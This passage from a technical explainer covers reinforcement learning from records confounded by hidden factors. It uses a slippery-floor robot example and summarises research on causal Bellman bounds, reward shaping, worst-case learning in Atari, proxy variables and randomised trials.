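Records from other operators can narrow these ranges, though more records from the same operator would not. Suppose two more people work on the same floor without feeling the grip. One takes long steps 95% of the time, and those steps earn an average reward of 0, so the range for long steps is −0.05 to 0.05. The other takes short steps 95% of the time, and the range for short steps is 0.14 to 0.24. Combined with the first operator's limits, these records show that long steps are worth between 0 and 0.05 and short steps between 0.14 and 0.24, so the robot can safely choose short steps. The robot doesn't need to know which of the three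 operators felt the grip, as long as the floor was equally slippery for all of them.

### The causal Bellman equation

In a longer task, the hidden factor can also distort the record of where each action leads. Li and colleagues therefore apply the same reasoning to the next state. Their *causal Bellman equation* works backwards from the end of an episode, and $\bar V_h(s)$ is an upper limit on the return that the robot can expect from state $s$ at step $h$:

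$$\bar V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[P(a\mid s)\big(\tilde r(s,a)+\mathbb E[\bar V_{h+1}(s')]\big)+P(\neg a\mid s)\big(r_{\max}+\max_{s'}\bar V_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big]$$

The equation uses the recorded rewards and next states for the fraction of times the operator chose $a$. For the rest, it substitutes the highest possible reward and the best possible next state. With records from several operators, the learner computes a limit from each and keeps the lowest.

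The limit can be far too high. Over ten steps on the slippery floor it is 10, while the robot can earn only 2 on average. But when the limit is used as a potential, only the differences between states matter. For the hallway, Li and colleagues report limits of 9.0 for the unstable posture and 9.5 for the stable one in their main text, and 7.6 and 9.3 in an appendix. Both pairs are well above the true values, but in each pair the stable posture correctly has the higher limit.

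An upper limit suits their learner, which also uses the potential to cap its value estimates. If the potential were too low, the robot could keep undervaluing a good state no matter how often it visited that state. They prove that, with a valid upper limit, the robot wastes fewer attempts on clearly inferior actions. Their bound on the loss from those actions grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth.

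The guarantee requires every action to appear in the records, but in practice the program skips any that are missing. If an operator took only short steps, the computed limit would be 0.2 per step even if long steps were worth 0.5.

### Wind that only the operators could sense

Li and colleagues tested these potentials in small simulated grids where wind can blow the robot into lava. The operators could sense the wind, but the records didn't include it. In three of the four maps, a long way round was safe, but some operators took risky routes or went for coins near the lava. On two of these maps, the adventurous operator crossed only when the air was still, so the crossing looked safe in the records even though the wind blew there 70% to 80% of the time.

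The table shows the share of states in which the trained robot chose the best action.

| Method | Open grid | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with the causal limit | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Shaping with the highest recorded values | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Shaping with the average recorded values | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| BCQ, a standard method for learning from records | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

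In the open grid, knowing the wind made little difference, and all four methods did about equally well. The causal limit helped most in the maze, where two of the three coins were safe only for an operator who could sense the wind.

The same learner without shaping chose the best action in almost no states. This comparison is weak evidence of the records' value, because the unshaped version assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and started with estimates much too high for these grids. Li and colleagues also used only three random seeds for their learning curves.

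### Simulated robots with missing sensors

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) extended the method to robots that move continuously. They took records from controllers with full sensors and, for a robot hand, partly from people. From these records they deleted one or more sensor readings, and they trained a new robot that lacked the same readings. They tested 18 combinations of robot and missing readings.

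The exact equation doesn't work for continuous movement, because any precise action has a probability of zero and the program can't search every possible next state. Juliani and colleagues replaced the probability with the height of a fitted bell curve and searched for good next states only near the current one. Their potential is therefore an estimate that could fall below the true value. They also list a discount factor of 1 for the shaping term but 0.99 for the learner. This mismatch adds a small reward proportional to the potential at every step, so the shaping theorem doesn't strictly guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

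The table shows the best average return during training for some of the combinations. The learner with memory is a recurrent neural network that receives a sequence of past readings and gets no shaping.

| Robot and missing readings | No shaping | Causal potential | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper: torso angle and all joint angles | 304 | 305 | 460 |
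| Hopper: turning speeds of torso and joints | 372 | 1,442 | 3,468 |
| HalfCheetah: forward speed | 896 | 1,103 | 7,939 |
| Walker: forward speed | 3,640 | 4,295 | 1,105 |
| Ant: one turning speed of the torso | 3,750 | 2,963 | 1,225 |
| Mean of all 18, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.93 |
| Median of all 18, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Potentials from two methods that ignore hidden factors did worse than no shaping, averaging 0.85 and 0.96 on a scale where no shaping is 1. The causal potential usually helped, but about half of its average gain came from one setting, the Hopper with its turning speeds missing. Excluding that setting lowers the mean from 1.29 to 1.14. The causal potential made no difference when all the angles were missing.

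The learner with memory did very well on some robots and failed on others. Memory can replace a missing speed reading, because the robot can work out its speed from successive positions. Without a grip sensor, the robot couldn't work out its grip on the slippery floor in the same way, because the grip at one step is unrelated to the grip at the next.

### Planning for the worst case in Atari games

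The lower limits let the learner instead train on the records alone and plan for the worst case. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) replaces the best reward and next state in the causal Bellman equation with the worst ones and tests the result on 12 Atari games. In these tests, a skilled program played with the full screen, and the learner received its records with part of the screen masked.

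In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The skilled program tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better in the records than they were. The cautious learner aimed for the corners instead and won by 21 points on average, the highest possible margin. A standard learner trained on the same records lost by about 21.

Across the 12 games, the cautious learner averaged 1.04 and the standard learner 0.10, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled program scores 1. Another standard learner, which played the masked games itself, reached only 0.13 after a million steps, though its scores began to rise after about three million.

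These results are much better than the slippery floor example would suggest, since the same cautious rule chooses long steps there. Part of the reason may be that players didn't need much of the hidden information. A Pong player, for instance, doesn't need the scoreboard and can beat this opponent by following only the ball. The lower limit also favours actions that the operator chose often, which is sensible when the operator plays well and the hidden information isn't needed.

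### Recovering the reward from indirect signs

Records sometimes contain *proxy variables*, which are imperfect signs of the hidden factor. Suppose the grip now stays the same for several steps, and a camera rates the shine of the floor at each one. Each rating matches the grip 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The operator, who goes by feel, misjudges the grip 10% of the time. Recorded long steps then average 0.8, still far above their true value of 0. Sorting them by the camera's previous rating gives:

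| Previous rating | Average reward of the long step | Current rating is "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 78% |
| Bad | 0.38 | 62% |

Over all steps, the current rating is "good" half the time. Both columns of results rise in a straight line with the share of steps on good grip, so we can extend the line. The average reward drops from 0.95 to 0.38 as the share of good ratings drops from 78% to 62%, and at 50% it reaches 0, the true value of a long step. With $O'$ for the previous rating and $O$ for the current one, the same calculation is

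$$\mathbb E[r\mid do(a)]=\mathbb E[r\mid O',a]\;P(O\mid O',a)^{-1}\,P(O)$$

The first factor is a row of average rewards, one for each previous rating. The inverse corrects for the camera's errors and the operator's selection together, even if the error rates are unknown.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, chain corrections of this kind over a whole episode, using past and present observations as the signs. Their method needs an extra observation from before the first step, and its matrices must have inverses. They point out that the matrices have no inverses if the hidden factor changes independently at every step. The previous rating would then carry no information about the present grip, so the two rows of the table would be the same. The rows would also be the same if the operator never misjudged the grip, because every recorded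 long step would be on good grip.

They tested the method on a simulated clinic where doctors knew each patient's risk but didn't record it. The policy trained with the correction earned about 1.4% more reward than one trained without it. The clinic has four visible health states and two levels of risk, which make eight combinations. One of the matrices that must have an inverse is therefore eight by four, and only square matrices have inverses, so the test can't have met the condition as stated. The method corrects only the rewards. It still predicts the next state from averages over the operator's choices, so on the slippery floor it could underestimate how often long steps lead to a fall.

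Lu and colleagues warn that proxy methods rest on strict assumptions, and that nobody knows whether real data meet them. Instead, they trained a neural network to model the hidden factor along with everything else. In a simulated pendulum task with a two-valued hidden factor that stayed fixed throughout each sequence, the network's estimates formed two clear clusters. The researchers acknowledge that this type of network can also give the wrong answer, because different hidden factors can explain the same data equally well.

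Liao and colleagues combine several sets of records, each supplying part of the missing information. One set might contain proxies and another an *instrument*, which changes the operator's action and affects the reward only through that action. In the slippery floor example, a timetable that sometimes makes the operator hurry could be an instrument, provided that hurrying doesn't also make the operator clumsier. This method also requires someone to know how the factors affect one another and which factors differ between the sets.

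### Adding a sensor or running a trial

The table compares these methods with two that are more direct: a grip sensor and a trial in which the robot picks its steps at random. The proxy row uses the version of the floor where the grip lasts for several steps.

| Method | Average reward per step | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the recorded averages | 0 | Operator's choices unrelated to grip |
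| Worst-case limits, one operator | 0 | Known range of rewards |
| Worst-case limits, three operators | 0.2 | Operators who favour different steps |
| Proxies in the records | 0.2 | Lasting grip and some operator mistakes |
| Robot's own random trials | 0.2 | Permission to slip |
| Camera on the robot, right 80% of the time | 0.4 | A sign available before each step |
| Grip sensor on the robot | 0.6 | A sensor that works on this floor |

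Only the last two rows exceed 0.2, because in those the robot can match its steps to the grip. Even an unreliable camera doubles the reward. When the camera indicates a good grip, a long step earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and otherwise the robot takes a short step for 0.2. In a small simulated test in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy that could see an imperfect sign of the hidden factor earned about 65% more reward than one that could not.

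A sensor can also help when its readings appear only in the records. The learner averages the reward separately for good and bad grip, then weights each average by how common that grip is, as in the formula for $do(a)$ above.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) requires in general that the measured variables account for every common cause of the action and its outcome, and that none of them be an effect of the action. The records must also include each action under each condition. If the operator misjudges the grip 10% of the time, the records include some long steps on bad grip, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the operator never takes a long step on bad grip, the records contain no average reward for that case, and the sensor can't supply it.

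A randomised trial works even if nobody has identified the hidden factor. If the robot chooses its steps by a coin toss, grip can't influence the choice, and the confounder becomes ordinary noise. The same is true of a robot that learns by its own trial and error without a grip sensor, since its choices can't depend on grip either. The causal potentials are meant for such a robot, which uses the records to guide its exploration and gets its rewards from its own experience.

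The drawback is that a trial with 100 long steps includes about 50 slips, and it still leads to the wrong choice about 2% of the time. Lu and colleagues call randomised trials the gold standard, but note that safety, law or ethics can rule them out. Li and colleagues mention that the problem can be avoided by controlling how the operator acts while making the records. For example, the operator could follow a coin toss on one step in ten and go by feel on the rest. The coin-toss steps alone would give the right averages, and the operator would be there to catch the robot when it slipped.
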